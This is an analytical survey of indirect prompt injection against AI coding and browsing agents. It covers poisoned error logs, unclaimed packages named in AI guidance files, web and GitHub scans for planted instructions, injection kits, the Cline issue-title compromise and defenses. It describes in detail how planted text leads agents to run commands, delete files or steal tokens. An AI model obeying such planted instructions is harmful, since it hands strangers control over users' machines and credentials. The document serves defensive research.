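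SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes Tenet as saying that this version of the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. This version changed a domain setting, so the figure does not directly measure how often an agent runs an attacker's command. Claude Code did run the attacker's code in the Datadog version, but SecurityWeek gives no success rate for it.

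The nine successes probably did not involve real targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* says that Tenet used the set-up Cloudflare recommends. It says that a trillion-dollar technology company and a leading AI laboratory use that set-up, but not that Tenet attacked them. Redirecting a real company's domain would have disrupted its website and email, so Tenet presumably used its own domain. The result therefore belongs with demonstrations on researchers' own machines.

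The same article begins by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. Its figures are that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. A customer of either service is vulnerable only if it also has an agent that reads these records and has permission to do something harmful. The article does not report how many customers have such an agent.

### Guidance files that named unclaimed code

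Many websites now publish a guidance file for AI readers. It typically gives a brief description of a software product and explains how to install it, so that an agent does not have to search the full documentation. In August, Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) reported on a study of mistakes in these files. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies the researchers' company as Pandex.

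*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes a scan of 6,214 websites belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. The researchers found 8,265 guidance files, and 120 of them, each on a different site, pointed to a software package or web domain that nobody had registered. Some files contained a typo, while others named a package that had moved or a domain that had expired. Anyone could register the missing name and decide what code people would receive from it.

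The researchers registered a handful of the names and put harmless code behind them. They received a call-back from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more over time from other large companies and from startups. Tom's Hardware reports a first call-back after four minutes. It also gives 8,565 files, while Schneier on Security gives 8,265. It gives 237 faulty references, while Ars Technica gives 227 install commands. Each pair differs by a single digit, so these may be copying errors.

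About 2% of the websites had a faulty file, but this is not the share of companies whose agents ran the code. The call-backs came from whoever followed the instructions, who might not own the website that published them. A bank's agent, for example, might have read a software supplier's guidance file. To calculate a success rate, the researchers would need to know how many agents had read the files that pointed to the names they registered.

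A call-back also does not prove that an agent was involved, because security companies automatically download and run new packages to check them for malware. Sophos describes an Anthropic test in which a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public registry. In the hour or so it was available, 15 outside systems downloaded it, including a security company's scanner. A call-back after four minutes could easily have come from a scanner too.

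To distinguish agents from scanners or curious employees, Pandex's code recorded which programs had started each installation. According to Schneier on Security, these records showed that Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes were involved. This is good evidence that agents installed the code at some companies, although Schneier on Security does not say how many of the few dozen call-backs this evidence covers. The press accounts of agentjacking do not explain how Tenet made the same distinction.

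In the guidance-file study, the agents followed genuine documentation, and the outsider controlled only the code that it led to. The researchers planted no instructions, so this was not indirect prompt injection in the strict sense, and training a model to ignore planted text would not help. As with the 0DIN demonstration, it is unclear how much the agents added to the risk. Tom's Hardware reports that in one case somebody had already used the method to deliver real malware.

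### Testing without permission

It is unclear whether the organisations in Tenet's study had agreed to take part. Pinggy calls them "consenting", but the summary of Tenet's report does not mention consent. HEAL Security writes that Tenet found the exposed organisations by searching public sources, and that the test code labelled its messages to Tenet as a security scan for responsible disclosure. Such a label is most useful to people who find the messages without expecting them.

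The results are weaker evidence if a company's security team knew about the test, because the team might have asked an agent to look at the planted report, and the user's request would then not have been independent of the researchers. If nobody knew, the test was more realistic, but Tenet ran code on people's computers without their permission, which can be illegal in many countries even if it does no damage.

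According to HEAL Security, Tenet's code checked whether sensitive material such as access keys was present, measured the size of some configuration files, and sent a summary back. Tenet describes the research as "breaching nothing", which is hard to accept if the owners had not agreed. A real intruder might begin by collecting the same information. A simple call-back would have proved that the command ran, although it would have revealed less about what an attacker could steal.

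There is a reasonable case for such tests, because a company may not believe that its agents are vulnerable until a harmless attack succeeds, and criminals will attack without permission anyway. Registering an unclaimed name also keeps it from criminals while the researchers hold it, but this protection does not require running code on other people's machines. For example, a researcher at the security company Aikido registered a package name that agents' skills had been recommending by mistake, and left a harmless placeholder there.

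After Anthropic tests reached other companies' systems, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* argued that ordinary people who did the same would face "serious legal questions". Those intrusions were accidents, but Tenet and Pandex meant their code to run on outside machines. Both took care to make the code harmless, but they could not know what every machine was doing when the code ran. Even harmless code can lead to an expensive investigation at a company that finds it.

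Researchers could avoid much of this conflict by borrowing a practice from phishing tests, in which managers agree to a fake attack without telling most employees. The developers would then use their agents as usual. The company could limit what the test code collects and tell the researchers how many agents had read the planted text. The drawback is that companies willing to take part may be more careful than the rest.

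### Real permissions and real requests

Unlike laboratory tests, the call-backs are direct evidence that an outsider's code can pass every stage of the chain in ordinary use. Employees at the organisations that Tenet and Pandex reached had chosen the agents' tools and approval settings for their own purposes. Where an agent ran the test code, those settings had failed to stop it, and an employee's ordinary request had probably led the agent to the code.

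A call-back does not show how the code passed the permission check. Some users may have turned on automatic approval, while others may have seen the command and approved it. An approval prompt would add protection for the first group but has already failed to protect the second, so a company needs to know which happened before deciding what to change.

Neither study gives a success rate for agents in ordinary use. Estimating one would require data from the companies that deliver the planted material. Sentry could count how often agents retrieved the fake reports, and a website's owner could count visits to its guidance file. Dividing the confirmed agent call-backs by those counts would give a rough rate.

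## Searches for planted instructions on the web and in user traffic

Tenet and Pandex planted their own test material, so their call-backs don't show what other people plant. Several groups have searched for instructions planted by others on public web pages, on GitHub and in the text that people send to AI models.

These searches mostly measure how many instructions people plant. News reports often confuse that number with how many times agents read the instructions and how many commands run as a result. A single planted instruction may reach thousands of agents or none.

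### Google's search

In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a report on its search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. A program first looked for phrases common in known prompt injections. Google's model Gemini then judged whether each matching passage fit the page's subject, and people checked what remained. These later steps mattered because most of the first matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

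Most of the genuine instructions found were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise the page, attempts to promote a business in AI search results, or notices telling AI systems to stay away. One site sent AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of instructions were meant to steal data, and others were meant to make an agent delete all the files on its user's machine. Google considered the destructive ones unlikely to work. It saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, and thought individual site owners had written most of the instructions as experiments or jokes.

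The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so this could be a rise from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It also doesn't say whether the figure adjusts for changes in the archive's size. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because agents can now do more and attackers can use them to prepare attacks.

### A count of planted instructions

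Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, did publish counts. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases, which they compiled by taking phrases from published attacks and adding variants with similar words swapped in.

The search produced 27,860 matches. The researchers grouped similar matches and reviewed them by hand, except for those in a page's headers, the technical information that a server sends along with the page. They accepted all header matches as real because articles about prompt injection would not put their examples there. In total, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

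The paper's headline total is higher, at 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages, because it also counts instructions found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The researchers searched these services only for pages containing the phrases, so those results cannot be used to calculate a rate per million pages.

About 70% of the 15,387 instructions were in parts of a page that browsers never display. That sounds sinister, but site operators had written about 81% of the Common Crawl instructions themselves, and fewer than 2% were in visitors' comments. Many of the operators wanted to keep AI systems from copying their pages. The main purposes were as follows, with some instructions counted under more than one:

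| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce nonsense | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Run a command | 157 | 24 |
| Leak data | 13 | 10 |

Even if all 157 command instructions had come from Common Crawl, there would be only one for every 7.6 million addresses. The paper's examples would delete a database or a machine's files. These commands would be very damaging if they worked, but they would give whoever planted them no data and no control over the machine.

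There are probably far fewer independent authors than instructions. 54 templates account for 95% of the finds, and one of them appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, perhaps because a single operator or piece of software put it there. Khodayari and colleagues also checked archived copies of the affected pages and found that about two-thirds of the copies from a year earlier already contained planted text. This fits standing notices to AI crawlers better than short criminal campaigns.

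### Whether models obeyed

To test whether the instructions worked, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they were on. Each model received every page in four formats, making 5,200 runs. People checked each response.

| Models | Runs | Obeyed the instruction | Pointed it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
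| Large, open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

Overall, the models obeyed in 81 runs (1.6%). The highest rate the paper reports, 8%, is an average across small models given the page as plain text, so an individual model may have obeyed more often. In six runs, a model recognised the planted instruction and obeyed it anyway.

Plain text was the riskiest format across the models, at 3.9%, compared with 1.1% when they received the page's code. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows an instruction was in a hidden part of the page. Khodayari and colleagues caution that some models could not process the longer formats, and 20.3% of the runs with page code ended in an error. But leaving out those runs raises the 1.1% only to about 1.4%, so errors explain little of the difference.

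These percentages measure how often the models obeyed the planted instructions, which usually meant doing something like filling a summary with random numbers. The models had no tools, so they could not run commands, and the researchers say they did not test complete agents. The instructions were whatever site owners had happened to write, so a low rate is weak evidence that the models would resist a skilled attacker.

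### What a phrase search misses

Common Crawl skips websites that require a login or forbid crawlers, which excludes most social media. It also contains no email, company chats or private code repositories, so it would miss messages sent directly to a particular company, which is probably how an attacker would target one. A site can also show planted text only to AI agents and give the archive an ordinary page. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound, and add that it leaves out instructions in images and many in languages other than English.

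Searching for known phrases also mainly finds attacks that use those phrases. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found openly tell the model to drop its task, and they suggest that defenses start with that pattern. But the 99% figure partly reflects how they searched, since many of their search phrases were instructions of that kind. Their search would probably have missed several attacks that worked in demonstrations. For example, Tenet's planted reports resembled Sentry's own advice, and the instructions in the 0DIN attack looked like ordinary project setup steps.

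Phrase searches can also produce many false alarms. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, by Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo of the security company Radware, searched a month of GitHub posts for a similar list of 3,721 phrases. After they excluded text from review tools and repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false alarms, mostly ordinary English or discussions of security flaws.

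### Hidden text on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo then searched for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents, a method that does not depend on wording. The search covered about 143 million issues, proposed changes and comments, including every public issue and proposed change from June to September 2026.

About 4.9 million posts contained hidden text, nearly all of it harmless. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141. A program then removed 7,890 whose hidden text came entirely from the projects' own templates for new posts, and people reviewed each of the remaining 5,251. They found 2,281 posts with hidden text meant for AI agents. Two-thirds of these were messages from projects to their own agents. Most of the rest steered what an agent wrote or restricted what it could do. Forty-three were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million posts searched.

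The models labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 posts as attacks, but human reviewers confirmed only 32 of those. The reviewers found another 11 attacks among posts that the models had put in a different category, which brought the total to 43. A count based on the models' labels would have been about 24 times that number.

The 43 attacks are better evidence than the web surveys about agents that run commands. In 24 of them, the attacker addressed a particular agent that the project itself ran, such as one that sorts new issues. Nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project's set-up. In nineteen, the attacker tried to steal secrets such as access tokens, in at least two cases by having the agent run commands. The targets included Google's and OpenAI's own coding-agent projects.

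Some of the 43 were much less serious. One account posted 11 of them in its own repositories, each with the same request that visiting agents endorse its projects. Others may have been researchers' probes. Nakibly and Babo excluded harmless tests labeled as such, but counted probes that sent data to collection services, because criminals can use those services too.

The share of new issues and proposed changes containing hidden text for agents more than doubled in four months, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million. The fastest-growing category was projects' messages to their own agents, which grew fivefold, so the increase was not mainly a rise in attacks. The search also could not count attacks in visible text, which agents read just as easily.

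### Examples from security companies

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* on 3 March 2026. The report describes 13 cases of planted instructions found through the company's monitoring. The clearest criminal case was a scam advertisement for "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve the scam.

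Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an ad checker in use, yet it describes indirect injection as "being actively weaponized". That description is fair if it means that criminals are trying the method, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the method is working.

The most common aim in Unit 42's data was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 does not give the total behind these percentages. The 14.2% is far above the share of instructions that Khodayari and colleagues classed as commands (about 1%), but the two groups collected different pages and classified them differently. Unit 42 rates severity by the action requested, so a crude command can count as "critical" even if no agent would obey it. One of its critical cases seems to be a site owner's attempt to punish AI systems that copy the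 site.

In April, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten live web pages that the security company Forcepoint had found by searching for four common phrases. One page contained instructions for agents with a command-execution tool to delete what looks like a backup folder. Another contained a request for a poem about corn. A third contained a request for a secret key, but it also mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking puzzle, so it may have been part of a game.

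Sewani writes that every case ends when "a real-world action executes", but gives no example of an agent that obeyed. Forcepoint's and Unit 42's collections both include at least one of the same pages, which told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, so adding such collections together would count some pages twice. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that another security company, Zscaler, had found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

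Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint use their reports to promote products that block such pages. The examples are probably genuine, since anyone could visit the pages, but the companies have a reason to emphasise the alarming ones. Some press coverage went further. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered Google's and Forcepoint's reports, described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. But Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions of any kind on only about eight pages in a million.

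### Detections in user traffic

A search of web pages cannot show whether a model ever received the planted text. Check Point, another company that sells security products, examines prompts, the text sent to AI models, so its data come closer to showing this. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of "longer malicious payloads" rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed.

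Check Point inferred indirect injections from prompt length rather than counting them directly, because planted text tends to reach a model inside long documents or an agent's working history. But a user can also paste in a long jailbreak, and a harmless document about prompt injection might set off the detector. Agents send models much longer prompts than people type, so wider use of agents could increase detections in long prompts even if attackers planted no more instructions than before.

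The report is fairly careful, saying that the pattern "suggests" that indirect injection is becoming more relevant in practice. Check Point's promotional page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, has the heading "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months", with no such caution. Neither page gives the number of prompts or says how many detections people checked. The 1% could be far too high, given how often the models in the GitHub study mislabelled harmless text as an attack. A detection also shows at most that planted text was on its way to a model, which might not have followed it.

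### Injection tools for sale

Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, writes that criminals were developing and advertising tools for planting instructions. The website eSecurity Planet published the report in August 2026 and updated it in November. The evidence comes from *Notes from Underground*, which the email-security company Proofpoint published in July, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other.

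Proofpoint's researchers found the tools advertised on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. They generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain planted instructions. Calendar invitations may be especially useful to attackers because some calendars add them automatically, so an agent could read one before its user has accepted or noticed it.

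The advertised tools do exist, since Proofpoint shows material they produced, but it is less clear whether they work. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would even read the instruction in one of the PDF files, because of where the tool put it. The examples are attempts to steal spreadsheets, financial data or passwords, rather than simply to run a command of the attacker's choice.

Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and has not seen criminals use them regularly or on a large scale. It suspects that most criminals have little reason to switch while deceiving people still works so well. The tools are still good evidence that some criminals expect a market for injection, and could let people with little skill plant instructions in private channels that web surveys cannot search.

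### From planted text to commands

The expected number of commands that run depends on all three quantities:

commands run = instructions planted × average readings of each × chance that a reading leads to the command

The number of planted instructions can be a very poor guide to the harm they do, because agents may read some far more often than others. Suppose one reading in 1,000 leads an agent to run the command. If agents read each of the 157 command instructions ten times, they would run one or two commands. If they read a single instruction on a busy page 100,000 times, they would run about 100.

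Khodayari and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how often agents read planted instructions. They found that the instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular websites and most concentrated on those ranked between 100,000 and one million, which agents probably visit less. But on GitHub, some agents start automatically when someone opens a new issue, so an attack aimed at one of them may need to be read only once.

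Khodayari and colleagues classed 598 of the planted instructions as honeypots, traps meant to make an AI visitor do something revealing, such as contacting a particular address. The owner of that address can see which visitors contact it, so some website owners may already know how often agents obey. Evidence that an agent ran a command on a user's computer is usually on that computer or in the agent's logs, so the known cases of planted instructions leading to commands come from investigations of particular incidents.

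## Recorded incidents

Investigators have reconstructed one case in which planted text very probably led an agent to run a real outsider's commands. It happened in early 2026 at Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. Three other incidents are often mentioned alongside it, but there is no public evidence that a model followed an outsider's instructions in any of them.

| Incident | Did a model obey planted text? | Did the outsider's command run? | Known harm |
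|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | No, the text never reached it | No | None to customers |
| Cline, January to February 2026 | Very probably | Very probably, on a build server | A stolen credential, and unwanted software on users' machines |
| jqwik, May 2026 | No, in the one documented encounter | No | None reported |
| Miasma, June 2026 | The attack did not need a model to obey | The worm ran, but it is unclear how often a coding agent started it | Theft of developers' credentials |

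### The agent that sorted Cline's bug reports

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an agent to sort new issues on the project's GitHub page. It ran on a build server and started whenever anyone with a GitHub account opened an issue. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the agent had a tool for running commands, so a stranger could write an issue title that made it run them.

The agent could read the repository and reply to issues, but it could not change the code. However, its job shared a cache with the job that published a new test version of Cline every night. GitHub keeps files in this cache between automated jobs to save time. An outsider who controlled the agent could leave files there for the nightly job to load. The nightly job held credentials for publishing both test versions and ordinary releases of Cline, which had recently reached five million installs.

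In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes how he found the weakness and tested its first step on his own copy of the repository. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, ran his code in every attempt, but he does not say how many attempts he made. The same model had resisted 99.5% of attempts in Gray Swan's competition.

One likely reason for the difference is that Cline's developers had inserted the issue's title directly into the agent's instructions, so the model had little basis for treating it as a stranger's text. In *LivePI*, OpenClaw's group chats had a similar flaw, and every attack through them worked. It may also have helped that Khan's request looked like preparation for the sorting job, and that he could practise on his copy as often as he liked.

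### From the first report to the altered release

Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026. He followed up with emails and a message to Cline's chief executive, but Cline did not act until Khan published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes.

By then an outsider had already used the weakness. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched a public archive of GitHub activity and found that an unknown account had copied Cline's repository early on 28 January, UTC. Twelve minutes later, the account opened an issue with a planted instruction in the title. Within about five minutes, it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". It opened and closed more test issues over the next three days.

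The archived issue shows that the exploitation began 12 days before Khan's disclosure, although Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an early account, dates it to eight days after. Khan's article therefore cannot have given the outsider the idea, but his tests may have. They had been public on GitHub since 2 January, and the planted instruction closely resembled them.

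Khan had been checking Cline's automated jobs for signs of an attack. Between 31 January and 3 February he saw the nightly release job fail in a way typical of a cache-tampering tool he had published. On 10 February someone emailed him anonymously, claiming to hold working credentials for two of Cline's publishing channels. He passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all the credentials.

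Cline's staff had deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry that distributes Cline's command-line program. They had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. On 17 February somebody used the exposed token to publish an altered version of the program. The security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes, but it stayed available for about eight hours.

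The altered version differed from the previous one only in its version number and a script that installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent that researchers attacked in *LivePI*. Cline's editor extensions, which have far more users, were unaffected.

### Was it an end-to-end success?

No public log shows whether Cline's agent ran the outsider's command on 28 January, so part of the chain rests on inference.

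| Link in the chain | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider planted an instruction | Documented | Archived copy of the issue |
| The agent read it | Inferred | Every new issue started the agent, with the title in its instructions |
| The agent ran the outsider's command | Inferred | The method always worked on Khan's copy, and the release job failed days later |
| The outsider stole the npm token | Inferred | The anonymous email, and the token's later use |
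| Somebody published an altered release with the token | Documented | Cline's account and the registry's records |
| Users' machines installed OpenClaw | Documented, but not counted | The contents of the release, and a rise in OpenClaw installations |

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Khan considers the issue-sorting agent the "most obvious path" into the release job but says the entry point is unclear. It is also uncertain whether the person who opened the issue in January published the release in February.

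The attack most likely succeeded end to end on Cline's build server, although some links between the events are inferred. The planted issue, the failed release jobs and the use of a stolen token came in the order the attack would produce, and Khan had shown that the first step worked.

Users installed or updated a package, and the package ran an ordinary installation script. No agent on their machines obeyed planted text, so the outsider probably hijacked only one agent, however many people received the altered release.

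### About 4,000 downloads

Likhith (2026), in StepSecurity's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that people downloaded the altered release about 4,000 times. The Hacker News (2026) repeats the figure and credits StepSecurity. By March, LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) was using the figure as a count of compromised machines, in a headline taken from a company blog.

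Far fewer than 4,000 machines may have been compromised, because build servers may download a package again for every job and security scanners download new releases to inspect them. The number could also be higher than the download count suggests, because some companies download a package once and distribute it internally.

The download figure is about normal for Cline's program. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes an estimate of around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. Microsoft provides better evidence that the script ran on real machines. The Hacker News quotes the company as seeing a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

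Cline describes OpenClaw as a legitimate program that poses no security risk, and reports that nobody accessed users' data. Likhith says installing it without permission is dangerous because it keeps running in the background and can access files and credentials. He also cites a serious flaw in older versions, but the script installed the latest version. A reader of LWN pointed out that OpenClaw does nothing useful until someone connects it to a language model.

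The harm to users was probably small, but only because the outsider chose a harmless program. The outsider could have used the same token to deliver malware to everyone who installed the release.

### What Cline changed

Cline removed the issue-sorting agent and said any replacement would have no shell access. It stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and it stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials. Each release now carries a record of the build that produced it. When staff replace a credential, they must now test that the old one no longer works.

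Most of these fixes do not involve language models. A separate cache might have confined the outsider to the agent's own job, and revoking the right token would have prevented the February release even after the theft. Cline also promised to monitor its security inbox, where Khan's first email had gone unanswered for more than five weeks.

### Amazon Q

Amazon Q is a coding assistant whose extension for the editor Visual Studio Code had nearly a million installs in July 2025. An outsider obtained an access token with more permissions than it needed and used it to add code to the extension's public repository, without needing to deceive an agent. Amazon then shipped that code in a release, according to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business.

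The added code was meant to start the Amazon Q agent whenever the user opened the extension, according to the official vulnerability notice in Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*. It would have told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. But a syntax error prevented the code from running, so the model never received the instruction. AWS found no changes to customers' systems.

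SC Media reports that the outsider claimed to have deliberately written defective code as a warning to Amazon. That fits AWS's explanation, since the syntax error may have been intentional. Nobody knows whether the agent would have obeyed a working version. An outsider whose code is already running on a machine has little need for an agent, because the code could delete the files itself.

The Amazon Q release had passed every check, and only a mistake in the outsider's code kept it from running. The OECD incident monitor's AI-generated entry, *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), instead attributes the lack of damage to "safeguards", which readers could take to mean that a defense had worked.

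### jqwik

jqwik is a library for testing Java programs. On 25 May 2026 its maintainer, Johannes Link, released a version that printed an instruction for AI agents during every test run, telling them to delete the project's jqwik tests and code. Link hid the line from people watching the tests run but left it in the recorded output, which a coding agent reads to find out what went wrong. Link considers generative AI unethical and called the line "openly communicated resistance", according to *Protestware for coding agents* (2026).

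The planted text reached at least one agent in ordinary use. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) recounts that Claude Code noticed the text on the first test run, refused to act on it and traced it to the library. The user then reported it. On whether the attack worked, Snyk writes, "Mostly no, from what's been reported". One refusal is too little evidence to say how other agents responded, especially those running on weaker models.

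Link softened the instruction in the next version, asking agents not to use the library and to disregard its test results. Both versions came from the project's rightful owner, so they would have passed a check that the package was genuine. Most automated scanners would also have missed the change, because they look for suspicious behaviour such as network connections, and this code only printed text.

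Whether this was an attack depends partly on the definition. Snyk's article calls the planted line a "supply chain weapon", and the first clear example of one from a project's own maintainer, but also "not a real attack". Link was entitled to tell people not to use agents with jqwik but had no authority over the files on their computers, so by that standard the line was an attempted injection. The only agent known to have encountered it refused to follow it.

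### Miasma

Miasma is a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that steals developers' credentials and uses them to infect more software projects. iThome's *Miasma蠕蟲原始碼外洩，供應鏈攻擊工具包現身GitHub* dates its first wave to 1 June 2026, when it infected 32 official packages from the software company Red Hat in 72 seconds. Miasma is a variant of an older worm, Shai-Hulud, whose source code a hacking group had published in May.

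On 5 June the attackers added malicious files to a Microsoft project called durabletask. They used the same contributor's account as in an attack on 19 May, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. Either nobody had replaced the account's access token after the May attack, or the worm had stolen the new one.

Earlier waves ran their code when somebody installed an infected package. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* reports that the June files instead contained settings that made certain editors and coding agents run a program as soon as a developer opened the project. The software around the model started the program, so the model did not have to process an instruction or choose an action. As with Plugin4Shell, training the model to resist injection would not have helped.

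Hours later GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories in under two minutes. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* treats all 73 as infected, but HaystackID's *When the worm targets the assistant* notes that the public record does not establish whether the disabled repositories carried the code that coding agents trigger. An infected repository harms a developer only if they open it in one of the affected tools. The thefts were real, but Miasma is evidence about malware that uses agent software and does not show how often models follow strangers' instructions.

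### Why there may be more cases

The Cline attack came to light largely by luck. The build server was temporary, and the planted title was visible for only about five minutes. The issue and the scripts it led to have since disappeared from GitHub. Bargury recovered the title only because an independent archive copies public activity there. No such archive exists for email or private chats, where an attack might leave no trace except in the agent's own logs, and many users do not keep a full record of what their agents read.

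Khan was watching Cline's build jobs closely but could not tell how the outsider had got in. The theft might never have become public if the outsider had kept the token without publishing anything. Without Khan's earlier report, investigators might have recorded the February release as an ordinary password theft.

Damage from an injection can also look like an agent's own mistake. Snyk advises anyone who ran an agent with the first altered version of jqwik to look for deleted tests they cannot explain. A developer who finds some may blame the agent, since agents sometimes delete things without an attacker's prompting.

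Companies may also be slow to publish what they know. Amazon learned of the code in its extension from outside researchers on 23 July, according to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025). Amazon published its notice that evening, after 404 Media had broken the story in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. McLaughlin, a journalist at The Information, wrote that AWS "failed the test" if the hacker had wanted to see whether it would own up.

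Monitoring can uncover more cases. Forever Security knew about the attempt on its customer's computer because its product was monitoring the agent. Radware's researchers found 43 attacks on GitHub, but the posts alone do not show whether any agent obeyed them.

### Why some counts are too high

Some incident lists include demonstrations. The OECD's monitor, for example, included 0DIN's test of Claude Code. Other lists include ordinary malware that happens to involve an agent. Amazon Q and Miasma belong on a list of attacks on coding tools, but counting them as successful injections would exaggerate how often models follow outsiders' instructions.

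Counting press articles can also overstate the number of incidents, because several articles may cover the same event. The AI Incident Database avoids this by grouping five reports and responses about Cline under a single entry. According to that entry, an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited prompt injection.

Between zero and four of the incidents in this section count as end-to-end attacks, depending on the criterion. None counts if the criterion is a public log of an agent obeying an outsider and running the command. If strong circumstantial evidence is enough, only Cline counts. Including every case in which planted text probably reached a model adds jqwik, and including every attack that involved a coding agent brings the total to four.

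## Training models and filtering inputs

When the jqwik library printed its instruction to delete a project's tests, Claude Code read the text and refused to act on it. Developers try to make such refusals more common by training models on examples of injection, teaching them to rank instructions by source, marking outside text as data, and running separate filters over what an agent reads. All of these methods work before the model proposes a command. They mostly lower P(obeyed | read), the chance that the model proposes the outsider's command after reading the message. A filter that removes the message before the model reads it lowers P(read) instead.

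### Training on planted instructions

To train a model against injection, a developer gives it an ordinary task, such as summarising an inbox, and plants an instruction in one of the emails. The developer rewards the model if it finishes the summary and ignores the planted text. Over many such tasks, ignoring planted instructions becomes its most likely response. Training against an attacker that keeps changing, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, makes it harder for the model to succeed just by recognising old attacks.

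Training makes some responses less likely, but it doesn't make any response impossible. It also works best on text that resembles the training examples, and nobody can test a model on everything an outsider might write.

A developer also cannot train the model to ignore every instruction it finds in outside text, because a coding agent has to follow a project's set-up guide, which consists largely of instructions. The model must therefore learn to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request. The attackers in the 0DIN demonstration and Tenet's tests exploited that judgement by making a command look like a normal step in the task.

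### Ranking instructions by source

Agent software usually sends the model its text in labeled sections, such as the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the results of tool calls. A developer can write training examples in which two sections conflict, and reward the model for following the one with more authority. The model then only has to detect that a tool result contradicts the user, not that it is an attack.

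Training a model to rank its sources works only if the software labels the text correctly. Cline's developers put strangers' issue titles inside the agent's own instructions, and OpenClaw passed group-chat messages to the model under the same label as the owner's requests. In both cases, even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would have given the attacker's text too much authority.

Ranking also helps only when instructions conflict. The command in Tenet's fake error reports and the planted items in *LivePI*'s to-do list both seemed to fit the user's request. How reliably the model follows the labels also depends on its training.

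### Marking outside text as data

Developers who can't retrain a model can still mark outside text in what they send it. David C mentions techniques from Microsoft for separating data from instructions, and also putting outside text inside XML tags, which are paired labels that show where a passage begins and ends. The developer then tells the model to treat the marked passage only as material to read.

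Marking adds little overhead and works with any model, but the model must still read the passage to summarise it or answer questions about it, and whatever it reads can influence what it does next. Instructions to distrust outside text held in Irarrázaval's email challenge but failed in Tenet's tests.

### Filters that screen what the agent reads

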